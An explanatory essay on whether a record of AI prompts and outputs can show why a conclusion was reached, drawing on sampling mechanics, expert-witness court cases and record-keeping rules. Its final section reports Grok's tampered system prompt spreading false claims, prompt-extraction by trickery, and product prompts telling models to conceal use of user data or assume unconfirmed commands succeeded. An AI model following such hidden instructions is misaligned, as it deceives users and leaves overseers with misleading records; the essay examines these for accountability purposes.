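# Can a record of prompts and outputs show why an AI-assisted conclusion was reached?

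## What a basic record contains and what can be asked of it

Courts, auditors and journals increasingly ask people who use AI language models at work to provide the tool's name, its version, the prompts (the text they typed) and the outputs (the text that came back). A log of these four things is a *basic record*. It is easy to keep, and a reader with no technical training can follow it. It is less clear whether it can show why someone reached a conclusion, because the user never sees much of what goes into a model's answer.

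In an invented case, an analyst at a manufacturing firm pastes two pages of a supplier's accounts into a chat assistant and asks whether the supplier is a credit risk. The assistant replies that the risk is high and cites thin cash reserves and a late filing. The analyst writes "high risk" in a memo, the firm turns the supplier down, and the analyst saves the tool's name, its version, the prompt and the output. Six months later the supplier's lawyer asks why the firm reached that conclusion, and the analyst hands over the file.

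### How the model produced the answer

The *context* is all the text a model receives when it answers. The analyst wrote only part of it. The application usually puts a *system prompt* in front, which contains instructions from the provider or the application's developer that users often cannot see. It may also add earlier turns of the conversation or documents fetched from a database. The *Glossary* published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the context window as a kind of working memory, separate from the much larger body of text the model learned from in training.

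The context goes to a *snapshot*, a fixed version of the model whose weights, the numbers that training produced, do not change. A version field does not always identify a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" names a single snapshot, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an *alias* that points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. If an analyst recorded only the alias, the record may not show which snapshot was used. Even a snapshot name does not identify the version of the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model. These can change while the weights stay the same, and Anthropic acknowledges that such changes occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

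The snapshot then computes a score for every token it could write next, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token, a step known as *sampling*. The chosen token joins the context and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called *temperature* controls how varied the picks are. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, the standard formula for its probability is

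*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Suppose the assistant has written "The credit risk is", and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next: "high" with a score of 2, "moderate" with 1.5 and "low" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 57%, 35% and 8%. At 0.5 they are 72%, 27% and 1%, and at 2 they are 47%, 36% and 17%. The analyst's file contains the word "high" in all three cases. It doesn't show whether the model would nearly always have written "high" or would have written "moderate" in about a third of runs.

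Some of the missing numbers are available if the developer requests them in time. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of the interfaces through which software calls the company's models, lists an option, off by default, that returns the probability of each token written, along with up to 20 alternatives at each position. The page also lists a *seed*, a number meant to fix the random draw, but OpenAI now marks it as deprecated and never guaranteed that it would make outputs repeat. Anthropic warns its customers that *nondeterminism*, getting different outputs from the same model and the same input, persists even at a temperature of 0. Users may not even have a temperature setting to record. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests that set the temperature for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model released in October 2026, can fail with an error.

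Many recent models write a *reasoning trace* before the answer, and the verdict can depend on a token sampled hundreds of tokens before the word "high" appears. By then the probability of "high" may be close to 100%, so even the token probabilities would make the answer look more settled than it was. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that those two models never return the raw trace. Developers get an empty field by default, or a summary if they request one. Recent models may also call tools, such as a web search or a calculator, before answering, and the results enter the context like any other text.

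| Ingredient of the answer | Does the basic record hold it? |
|---|---|
| The user's prompt | Yes |
| The rest of the context (system prompt, earlier turns, fetched documents) | Only what the user typed or pasted |
| The snapshot | Only if the version field holds a snapshot's name and not an alias |
| The provider's software around the model | No |
| Temperature, seed and other sampling settings | No |
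| Probabilities of the tokens that the model did not write | No |
| The reasoning trace | No, or a summary that appeared in the output |
| Tool calls and their results | Only if the output repeats them |
| The final output | Yes |

### Five questions in one

The lawyer's "why did you conclude this?" could mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

Asking why an AI-assisted conclusion was reached could simply mean asking what the analyst asked and what the assistant answered. The basic record shows this well, given some assurance that nobody has edited it or left exchanges out. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, a 2026 study of forensic work on the logs of AI agents, observes that a tool log can establish what an agent submitted and what came back, whereas an accompanying explanation records only what the agent said. Similarly, the analyst's file proves that the output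 mentioned a late filing, but not that the late filing had anything to do with the verdict.

The lawyer might instead want to know whether the same input would give the same answer again. Testing this takes many re-runs, in which someone sends the recorded prompt to the model again and compares the results, because each re-run is only one draw from the probabilities described above. The context and the model snapshot must also match the original. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage system built on language models, cautions that the same model identifier may yield different outputs later if the hosted model or the provider's infrastructure changes. Its published files omit the raw prompts and responses, so it claims only that others can check its calculations, not that they can replay its exchanges. The analyst has a prompt and a response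 but no calculations to check.

A model might answer "high" every time because of the cash reserves, the filing date or the supplier's name, and repeating the prompt would not show which. A *counterfactual test* can provide evidence by changing one part of the input, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how often the answer changes. The reasons in the output suggest which parts to change, but their *faithfulness*, meaning how far they name what actually produced the answer, also needs testing.

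A record of prompts and outputs also doesn't show how much the analyst relied on the assistant. The analyst may have half written the memo before the assistant replied, or may have read only the first line of the reply. Evidence of reliance has to come from drafts, edits, timestamps, colleagues and the analyst's own account. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined clinic where an assistant drafts visit notes and follow-up care starts to decline. Investigators there need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits, which they can't determine from prompts and outputs alone.

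Finally, the lawyer may be asking whether the supplier really was a bad risk. The evidence is the supplier's accounts, its payment history and how it fared afterwards, so a competent credit analyst could answer without the chat log. The answer is also independent of the others, since a model can repeat a mistake reliably, or give inconsistent answers and still be right in a given case.

### Causes and justifying reasons

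These questions rest on an older distinction between a cause of a conclusion, which brought it about, and a justifying reason, which counts in its favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but a corrupt Chancellor might introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Exposing her motive explains why she introduced the tax but doesn't change how strongly the reduction in obesity supports it.

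An example from the philosopher Keith Lehrer is closer to the analyst's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes a superstitious lawyer who believes, because of a card reading, that a client is innocent of a murder. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves the client's innocence, and recognises that it does. But the case is so emotional that only the cards can sustain the lawyer's belief. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that a belief resting solely on the cards is neither knowledge nor justified. An analyst who adopts "high risk" on the chat assistant's word and later finds good grounds for it in the accounts is in much the same position as the lawyer. Lehrer and Goldman disagree about whether the lawyer was entitled to the belief, but both can accept that the argument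 supports the conclusion.

Some causes of a belief could not be reasons for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, from the same entry, someone sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause the belief but is not evidence for it. The random draw that produced "high" instead of "moderate" is the same kind of cause.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions must preserve, similarly distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. Someone who challenges a conclusion may need only one of them. If the supplier claims that it was solvent all along, it can dispute the stated reasons without examining the model. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) identifies two ways to dispute a reason,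 which are to question whether it is valid and to point to another reason that overrides it. The supplier could show that the filing was on time, or it could concede that the filing was late and produce a guarantee from its parent company that outweighs the lateness.

But if the supplier suspects that the assistant marked it down because of the country it operates in, it needs counterfactual tests or equally direct evidence of what caused the verdict. Good reasons for the verdict don't answer this complaint, because they may not be what caused it.

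How much evidence a challenger needs also depends on what they want. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes information sufficient to start a review from information sufficient to overturn the decision. A few re-runs that come out "low" might well persuade the firm to review its decision, but on their own they would hardly show that the supplier deserved the contract.

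### Three views of what the record is for

People who write about these records disagree over how much they should expect from them.

Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that prompts are part of the method in mathematics, where language models have recently settled well-known conjectures, and that others must therefore be able to inspect them. When a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the announcement gave neither the exact model version nor the prompt. Boldt finds such omissions deplorable and compares them to alchemists keeping their experiments secret. A better example is the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July, which was published with its full two-page prompt, though again without the model version. Other mathematicians can learn from how the prompt told independent agents to pursue different approaches and had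 adversarial agents check the work. Boldt accepts that outputs vary, but chemists also describe their set-up in detail knowing that some chance remains, and others can repeat the experiment several times and compare the results.

Researchers in other fields mostly agree, at least on the basics. In the survey behind *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026), 87 of 89 participants considered it essential to name the model, and 82% stressed the exact version. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for literature reviews, requires the version, the configuration, the date and all prompts. Actual reporting is less consistent: *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found that the model version was reported for 65 of 69 research tasks, but the configuration for only somewhat more than half. However, the human-computer interaction researchers whose opinions appear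 in *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (2026) largely preferred to report only the prompts that matter to a paper's claims, and many aimed for a "soft reproducibility" in which someone could rebuild the technique with another model.

A more pessimistic view is that no log of a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's machines, can recover causes. The log records the input and output text, but the user cannot see the process that connected them. The provider may withhold the trace and alter the surrounding software without notice, and more diligent logging by the user fixes neither problem. Defenders of logs reply, first, that some causes are organisational. In another of the scenarios that Ojewale and colleagues describe, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank needs to know which prompt templates were active, whether anyone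 applied an emergency fix and who approved it. A good log can record all of this. Second, defenders appeal to a theory of causation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Kevin McCain, which holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second in a regular way. If that is right, an outsider can find causes by experiment without seeing inside the model. The pessimist can accept this and reply that the experiment requires access to the model, which a log does not provide.

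Others would rather check the conclusion, however it was reached. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, Francis Bacon considered a sound procedure a kind of proof, a view similar to the demand for prompts. But during the nineteenth century it became widely accepted that an idea's merit does not depend on how anyone arrived at it. The clearest example again comes from mathematics, where the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture first appeared in July 2026 as a social media post with no explanation, and readers could verify it by calculation. Boldt, who wants the prompts, also wants proofs in a form that a computer can check.

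*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) applies a similar idea to software engineering work that involves no theorems. It argues that traceability requires a record of the input, the resulting files, the check that somebody performed and the decision to accept the result, but doesn't require anyone to repeat the model's internal run. For the analyst, that would mean filing the accounts, the firm's credit criteria and a note of who compared the two. The firm in the example has no such note. This is as much a problem for the supplier as for the firm because, according to *Record Sufficiency*, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded.

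## Obtaining the record: what courts and record-keeping rules provide

The supplier's lawyer in the invented case got the analyst's file by asking for it. If the firm had refused, the lawyer would have needed a legal way to get it. In US civil cases that is usually *discovery*, the stage before trial in which each side can demand relevant material from the other. Expert witnesses are especially open to such demands, because a paid expert in federal court must submit a report that gives the basis for each opinion, and the other side may question how the expert reached it. In three recent disputes over experts who used AI, one expert could not recall his prompt, another's chat history ran to hundreds of pages, and a third expert's team had kept no complete log.

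### A forgotten prompt

*Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024) was a New York dispute over a family trust that owned a house on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The beneficiary argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold the house long before she did in 2022. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated the loss by assuming she had sold it in 2004 and invested $250,000 in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. Ranson cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chat assistant. When he testified, he could not recall what he had typed, what sources Copilot had used, or how it arrives at an answer. Of the four items in a basic record, the trustee's lawyers had little more than the name of the tool.

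Judge Jonathan Schopf then tried a prompt of his own. On a court computer he asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021, and got $949,070.97. The same question on two more court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The highest and lowest figures are about $2,800 apart, so the spread as a share of the average is

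(951,000 − 948,209.63) / 949,427 ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3%. Over sixteen years, a difference of 0.02 percentage points in the assumed annual return would be enough to produce it.

Schopf conceded that the variations were small but thought that any variation at all called Copilot's reliability into question. He had a point for this kind of question, because the sum has one right answer. A spreadsheet loaded with the fund's returns would give that answer to the cent on every machine, whereas a language model's answer can change from one run to the next. Three figures can also be close together and all be wrong, for instance because they all ignore taxes, and nobody testified about whether Copilot had allowed for taxes or fund fees. Nobody knew what Ranson's prompt was, so the judge could not rerun it, and there was no way to tell whether the wording, the model or chance explained why his first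 figure differed from Ranson's.

Ranson's testimony would have failed anyway. Schopf had already rejected it because the calculation started more than three years before the trust owned the house, left out expenses, and ignored the $485,000 the house sold for. Ranson had also skipped the full analysis that he called the industry standard, saying it was too expensive.

The additional objection to Copilot concerned the burden of proof. New York courts admit expert methods only if the relevant field generally accepts them, a test known as *Frye* after a 1923 case. Ranson insisted that experts in his field accept the use of AI tools, but could not name a publication to support that claim. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which New York's highest court allowed DNA-analysis software after a hearing at which experts explained its formulas and cited peer-reviewed articles. Preserving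 Ranson's prompt would have let the court repeat his query, but would not have supplied this kind of evidence.

The opinion is weaker where it relies on Copilot's description of itself. Schopf asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and took its advice to get a second opinion as a sign that its developers recognise the need for human checking. They may well do so, but a chatbot's description of itself is just another output and poor evidence of how the product works. The holding, which does not depend on this exchange, is that lawyers in Schopf's court must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing first. The ruling comes from one county's Surrogate's Court, which handles wills and trusts, so other courts are free to disagree.

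### A complete chat history

In January 2020, flammable gas from a worn and badly crimped hose exploded at Watson Grinding, a manufacturing plant in Houston, killing three people and destroying about 200 homes. Victims sued 3M, among others, over its servicing of the plant's gas detectors. 3M paid a mechanical engineer named Autenrieth $475 an hour for an opinion on whether that work met the standard of care. *AI prompts in discovery* (Swift, 2026) reports that a plaintiffs' lawyer noticed AI-sounding phrases in an exhibit and demanded the chat history, which came to 350 pages.

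The case became notorious for one prompt, which Koebler (2026) quotes from the court records in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. Autenrieth asked ChatGPT for "an exceptional expert witness report" that would defend 3M's standard of care and "show how 3M is 0% at fault". He had a draft seventeen minutes later. It began with a neutral statement of the question and stated that the court should decide how to divide legal fault, then concluded that 3M bore "0% technical causative responsibility".

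The log proves what Autenrieth asked for and that the figure he asked for came back. It was so effective in court because anyone could see this without re-running the prompt or understanding the model. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* reported in September 2026 that the plaintiffs also claimed he had used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of his report. Koebler says only "significant portions". The plaintiffs' claim may be right, but the prompt alone can't establish it. Someone has to compare the outputs with the report as filed and decide how to count a sentence that Autenrieth rewrote, or one that he pasted in and got back polished.

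The log also doesn't show what Autenrieth thought beforehand. He could have studied the service records, decided that 3M had done nothing wrong and then asked the AI to draft an opinion he already held. The wording of the prompt makes that harder to believe, but his notes and earlier correspondence would be better evidence either way. The prompt also doesn't show whether 3M's technician serviced the detectors properly, just as the Chancellor's corrupt motive didn't show whether the sugar tax would reduce obesity.

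The jury found 3M 30% responsible. Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' law firm, puts the award at $61.5 million for 24 survivors. Swift writes that the jury ordered 3M to pay this sum, but the company may owe less. In Texas, a defendant who is no more than half responsible generally pays only its own percentage, which would be about $18.5 million here. 3M is appealing. Juries don't give reasons for verdicts of this kind, so we can't tell how much the chat log contributed to this one.

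### An incomplete log

The prompts at issue in *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, also captioned *v. Equilon Enterprises*, may no longer exist. In 2021, the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and other operators of a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, accusing them of failing to prepare it for floods and severe storms. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to give an opinion on what Shell knew about those risks and when. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sift the documents Shell had handed over. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a case report by Kelly Twigger, quotes Oreskes as testifying that she used "AI as a sieve". According to CLF, the model returned lists of Bates numbers, the page numbers lawyers stamp on documents in a lawsuit.

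Oreskes disclosed the use of AI in her report, along with some search terms. Shell also wanted the prompts and outputs. Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), an earlier case report, traces how CLF's answer changed. In August 2025, CLF told Shell that it had stored no "experimental prompts". In December, Kaurov declared that he had not exported or preserved a complete log, which does not rule out a partial one. By June 2026, CLF said that no log existed in any form. The model version is also uncertain, because according to Minerva26's report the team used GPT-4.5 as well as GPT-4o.

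On 18 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Thomas Farrish, ordered CLF to disclose any prompts or queries that Oreskes or her team had used. He rejected all three of CLF's arguments. One was that prompts fall outside discovery. Farrish replied that an expert's methodology is open to discovery, and that how Oreskes narrowed Shell's documents to a workable set was part of her methodology. Another argument relied on an agreement between the parties that protected experts' notes and drafts. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) explains that such an agreement "must be quite clear" before a court will withhold relevant material because of it, and Farrish did not think it was clear that a prompt is a note.

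CLF's remaining argument was that it had nothing left to hand over, because Oreskes had used "search terms" and not "prompts". Courts normally accept a party's word that it has no more documents unless the other side has solid evidence to the contrary. Shell had such evidence because Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in his sworn declaration. Farrish did not rule that any prompts survived. According to the law firm Dechert, the order let CLF either disclose any prompts or state under oath that none existed, at the risk of sanctions if that proved untrue.

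The district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order on 3 June while he considered CLF's objections, and in November he overruled them all and affirmed the order in full. The exact date of the ruling is unclear. Minerva26 gives 6 and 11 November as signing dates in one place and dates the ruling 20 November in another. Donovan (2026), in *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling*, also gives 20 November, which may be the day the ruling became public.

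Oliver's ruling rests on two independent grounds. The first is Farrish's reasoning that prompts are part of a discoverable methodology. The second is that prompts that determine which documents an expert reads are part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions, which Federal Rule 26 requires the expert's report to contain. The second ground is stronger for challengers because an expert's report must state its basis even if no one asks for it. Material in discovery has to be requested, and CLF had argued that Shell never did so properly because it sent emails instead of formal requests.

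CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply. As of early December, Shell has a right to the record but may never see a prompt. Its best remaining chance is a copy held by someone else. Minerva26 points out that Microsoft's service may keep prompts and outputs temporarily to monitor abuse, and argues that CLF should have to request them because Kaurov was the customer. A temporary copy may well be gone, since the work was done more than a year ago. If Microsoft never kept one, the question becomes whether CLF took reasonable steps to preserve material it should have known would matter. A court can penalise a party that did not.

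### What the prompts would have shown

CLF's position deserves more sympathy than the courts gave it. CLF mainly argues that filtering documents is different from forming an opinion. Oreskes said she had read every document the model picked out and that AI had generated nothing in her report. If so, her opinions rest on documents that anyone can read, and the prompts add nothing to them.

Reading everything the filter returned would catch irrelevant documents, but not relevant ones the filter missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Shell handed over 100,000 documents, of which 2,000 mattered, and that the filter returned 1,500 of those along with 500 irrelevant ones. Oreskes could have thrown out the irrelevant ones by reading all 2,000 results, but she would never have seen the other 500 that mattered. If those happened to be the ones most favourable to Shell, perhaps because of how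 someone worded an instruction, her conclusion would have been skewed against Shell however carefully she read.

However, Shell has all the documents, so it can search them for whatever Oreskes missed and put the omissions to her at trial without seeing her prompts. The prompts would help with the narrower question of why she missed them. An instruction to find documents in which Shell admits to a risk would look very different in court from an instruction to find everything about the terminal. *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* (Clark, 2026) reports that Shell also wanted to know whether the model had hallucinated, or produced false information. The prompts alone would not reveal that. If the model was used as a filter that returns page numbers, checking for hallucinations requires comparing its outputs with the documents.

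CLF also compared its prompts to search terms. Melissa Weberman of the law firm Arnold & Porter told Clark that some people use AI almost like Google, and that lawyers had never thought of Google entries as discoverable. But the comparison doesn't help CLF much because, as Minerva26 notes, courts since *Da Silva Moore* (2012) have allowed discovery of the search terms and software settings that lawyers use to sort large sets of documents. Minerva26 also objects that prompts and search terms work differently. A keyword index finds the documents that contain a phrase, while GPT-4o receives an instruction, such as to read a document and say whether it discusses rising seas, and the keyword is only part of it. The user then looks at the results, changes the wording and tries again. A list of search terms leaves out the instruction and the attempts in between, so anyone who wants to know how the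 filter worked should ask for the full text sent to the model, each revision of it, and the lists that came back.

Prompts are more like notes. An expert who asks a research assistant to find relevant files does not normally have to hand over a transcript of the conversation, and US rules protect experts' drafts so that experts can work out their ideas in writing. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) warns that litigants may now demand every abandoned query, even those nobody would ordinarily have kept, and that courts have no settled way to tell prompts that shaped a method from discarded research. The firm also found little precedent for the May order, and CLF argued that the one decision Farrish had cited on methodology did not concern experts. Shell replied that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (eDiscovery Today, 2026).

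Swift worries that experts will adapt to disclosure. Autenrieth typed his instruction because a chatbot cannot take a hint, whereas a human assistant might have understood without a written instruction. Experts who learn that opponents will read their prompts can ask for five versions of an argument and pick the one that suits the client, leaving a log that looks innocent. This seems likely, and it will make the absence of an incriminating prompt weaker evidence as disclosure becomes routine.

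### Who can keep prompts private

Except for expert testimony, access to prompts depends heavily on who wrote them. Arnold & Porter's *The Emerging Framework on AI Prompts, Privilege, and Discovery* (2026) concludes from the decisions so far that the technology matters less than the author, the purpose and the provider's terms of service. The main protection is for *work product*, which is material a party or its lawyer prepares for a lawsuit. Prompts that a lawyer writes probably qualify. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, both summarised by Minerva26, people representing themselves also kept this protection, because typing something into an AI tool is not the same as showing it to the opponent. In *United States v. Heppner*, however, the court did not protect any of a criminal defendant's exchanges with a public chatbot, which he had used without direction from his lawyer.

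Under this approach, the analyst's chat would have little chance of protection, because the analyst wrote it to make a routine purchasing decision, with no lawyer involved and no lawsuit expected. If the supplier sued, it could probably get the chat, as long as the firm still had it.

### Rules that require a record in advance

A court can order a party to hand over only records that still exist, so a challenger is better off if a rule required the other side to keep them. Few rules clearly require anyone to keep prompts.

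In the newest US guidance, issued on 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the human instructions and decisions around its use of AI and of what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo singles out *zero data retention*, in which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. The memo tells prosecutors to ask whether this was a reasonable choice given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. It creates no new legal duty and prescribes no method of record-keeping. Companies that fear an investigation therefore have a motive to keep logs, but the supplier could not use the memo to demand a log.

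Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. For most of these systems, the Act describes what the logs are for, such as spotting risks and monitoring operation, but does not list prompts or outputs as required fields. Assessing the creditworthiness of natural persons is one of the high-risk uses, but the analyst's question would fall outside that category because the supplier is a company.

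The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. Anyone relying on the logging duty needs to check which dates apply to the system in question. The six-month minimum is also short. When the supplier's lawyer asked about the decision six months later, a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could already have started deleting them.

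Auditors work to a much stricter standard. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard AS 1215 requires an audit file that would let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job understand the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. The file must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. Firms must keep it for seven years. The international counterpart, ISA 230, applies a similar test, and international standards usually require firms to keep the file for at least five years.

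These standards predate chatbots and don't specifically address prompts, but they are a demanding test for a basic record. The analyst's file would fall short because it doesn't record anyone checking the answer against the accounts. Two other requirements of AS 1215 would have mattered in the court cases. The file must include information on significant matters that contradicts the auditor's final conclusion, which would make it harder to request five versions and keep only one. When documentation is missing, an oral explanation alone is not persuasive evidence that the auditor did the work, so an auditor in Ranson's position could not have filled the gap even with a better memory.

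Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would control what a court may hear. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert witness, the evidence would have to meet the same reliability requirements as expert testimony, including sufficient data and reliable methods. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The Supreme Court and Congress must still review it, so it could not take effect before December 2027. The text does not mention prompts, but in practice a party would struggle to prove that an AI output was reliable without producing the prompt, the version and some tests. The rule would not have affected the three cases above, since each of them had an expert witness.

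Under a Florida court rule that took effect on 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing vouches that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate. Minerva26 notes that the rule does not require lawyers to disclose that they used AI. Doing without a record makes sense for citations, because an opponent can look them up in minutes, however they were found. The rule would be of little use to someone in Shell's position, who wants to know how an expert's team selected its material.

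Journals tend to ask for more disclosure than Florida and less than Judge Oliver. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, wants authors to disclose whether they used AI tools and describe how. An author could satisfy that in a sentence or two, without including any prompts. The *GUEST* guidelines for literature reviews, which call for every prompt, would have covered almost exactly what Oreskes's team did, since a literature review begins by screening many documents for relevance. If Kaurov had followed them, CLF would have had a log to produce, and Shell could have tried the filter itself.

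## Finding what the record leaves out

The analyst's file could mislead the supplier's lawyer even if every word in it is accurate. The assistant may have read text that the analyst never saw, the analyst may have thrown away earlier attempts, or someone at the firm may have edited the file before handing it over.

### Text and settings the user never saw

An AI assistant may be following instructions that its user can't see. According to OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, instructions in the system or developer role take precedence over the user's. If the developer had told the assistant to rate any supplier with a late filing as high risk, that instruction could have determined the answer to the analyst's question without appearing in the file.

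In a similar public case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers to unrelated questions for several hours on 14 May 2025, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" had been made to the system prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time (Neowin, 2025). The person who made the change, whom xAI did not name, had bypassed the company's review process. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

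A user who logged an exchange with Grok that day had a record of the question and the irrelevant answer, but nothing that showed the cause. Outsiders can't fully check xAI's explanation, but it is consistent with the same claim turning up in many unrelated chats at once and stopping within hours. People noticed because the answers were so far off topic. A change that made an assistant slightly harsher on suppliers from one country would be much harder to spot, and the log of a single chat would not reveal it.

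xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. This helps, but a published prompt is not always the one in use. In July 2025 the company blamed a run of antisemitic answers on system prompt text that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the history of prompts xAI had published, and urged the company to update the public copy automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt.

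Most providers don't publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), which compared eight companies in November 2025, credits Anthropic and xAI with publishing theirs and found no transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, which conflicts with the institute's entry for xAI. xAI may have stopped updating its repository by then, or Willison may not count it as a major lab. Anyone who needs a Grok prompt should check that the repository has one for the right product and date.

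Anthropic's disclosure is also partial. According to its page *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. The published updates also don't apply to software that calls Claude through Anthropic's programming interface, where the developer writes the system prompt. So a lawyer who finds the published prompt for the right model and date may still not have the prompt that was used.

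How much this secrecy matters depends on what the prompts contain. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, classified 3,249 instructions from the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. Nearly every product had at least one instruction that protects users, but roughly 40% had at least one that works against them. One prompt told the model never to reveal that it was drawing on a user's information and to "subtly incorporate the user information into the responses without explanation". Another told the model to assume that a command had succeeded if the expected output did not appear, so a log from that product could include a success that the model had only been told to assume. The 40% figure is a share of products and does not measure how often such instructions change an answer.

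Developers have good reasons to keep prompts private. Lin and colleagues accept that secrecy protects a product's design and makes the product harder to attack, and they propose that independent auditors review the prompts in confidence. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories are expected to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which goes to the regulator but not the public. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) describe online communities that try to extract prompts from models by trickery. A prompt extracted this way is a model output, so some or all of it may be fabricated. A litigant would do better to ask a court to order disclosure under a confidentiality agreement, as courts often do with trade secrets.

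The problem mostly disappears when a firm runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. The Future of Life Institute observed of DeepSeek's and Meta's models in July 2025 that whoever hosts such a model chooses the system prompt, and so can record it.

Text other than the system prompt may also enter the context unseen. Some assistants keep a *memory* of earlier chats, so if the analyst had once complained to the assistant about this supplier's late deliveries, the complaint might have been in the context alongside the accounts. The prompt that xAI published for Grok 3, which the Chinese developer site Volcengine (2025) reposted, is a template with switches that turn memory and search on or off, so the model could receive different instructions for two people using the same product on the same day.

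Developers' logs can omit earlier turns too. OpenAI's interface lets a developer attach a new request to a stored conversation, and the software then places that conversation before the new input. A log of only the new input leaves out the stored conversation. OpenAI also offers *compaction*, which condenses a long context once it passes a set number of tokens. After compaction, even a full transcript of the conversation differs from what the model received.

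Search results are especially hard to recover later. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, ran each of 117 queries three times on each system. The recommended products and displayed sources varied substantially between repetitions, and an AI Overview appeared in only 134 of 351 searches. If the analyst's assistant had looked the supplier up online, a lawyer who repeated the search six months later would probably not see the same pages. The links in the answer help, but they don't preserve what the pages said that day, and the model may have read pages it did not cite.

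An application may also choose the model for the user. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router that sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower one that reasons at length. The name "GPT-5" in a record from that period doesn't show which model answered.

A record can also leave out default settings. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) made 1,200 calls to six models without setting a temperature or a seed. The providers did not disclose the values they used, so the study's deployment record lists those settings as "unknown". Depending on the model, between 22.5% and 68% of valid answers were the same six numbers. Żatuchin could not tell whether memorised text, sampling, routing, retrieval or cached answers caused the repetition. Writing "unknown" in the record is still better than leaving the field out, because a later reader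 can see that someone tried to find the setting.

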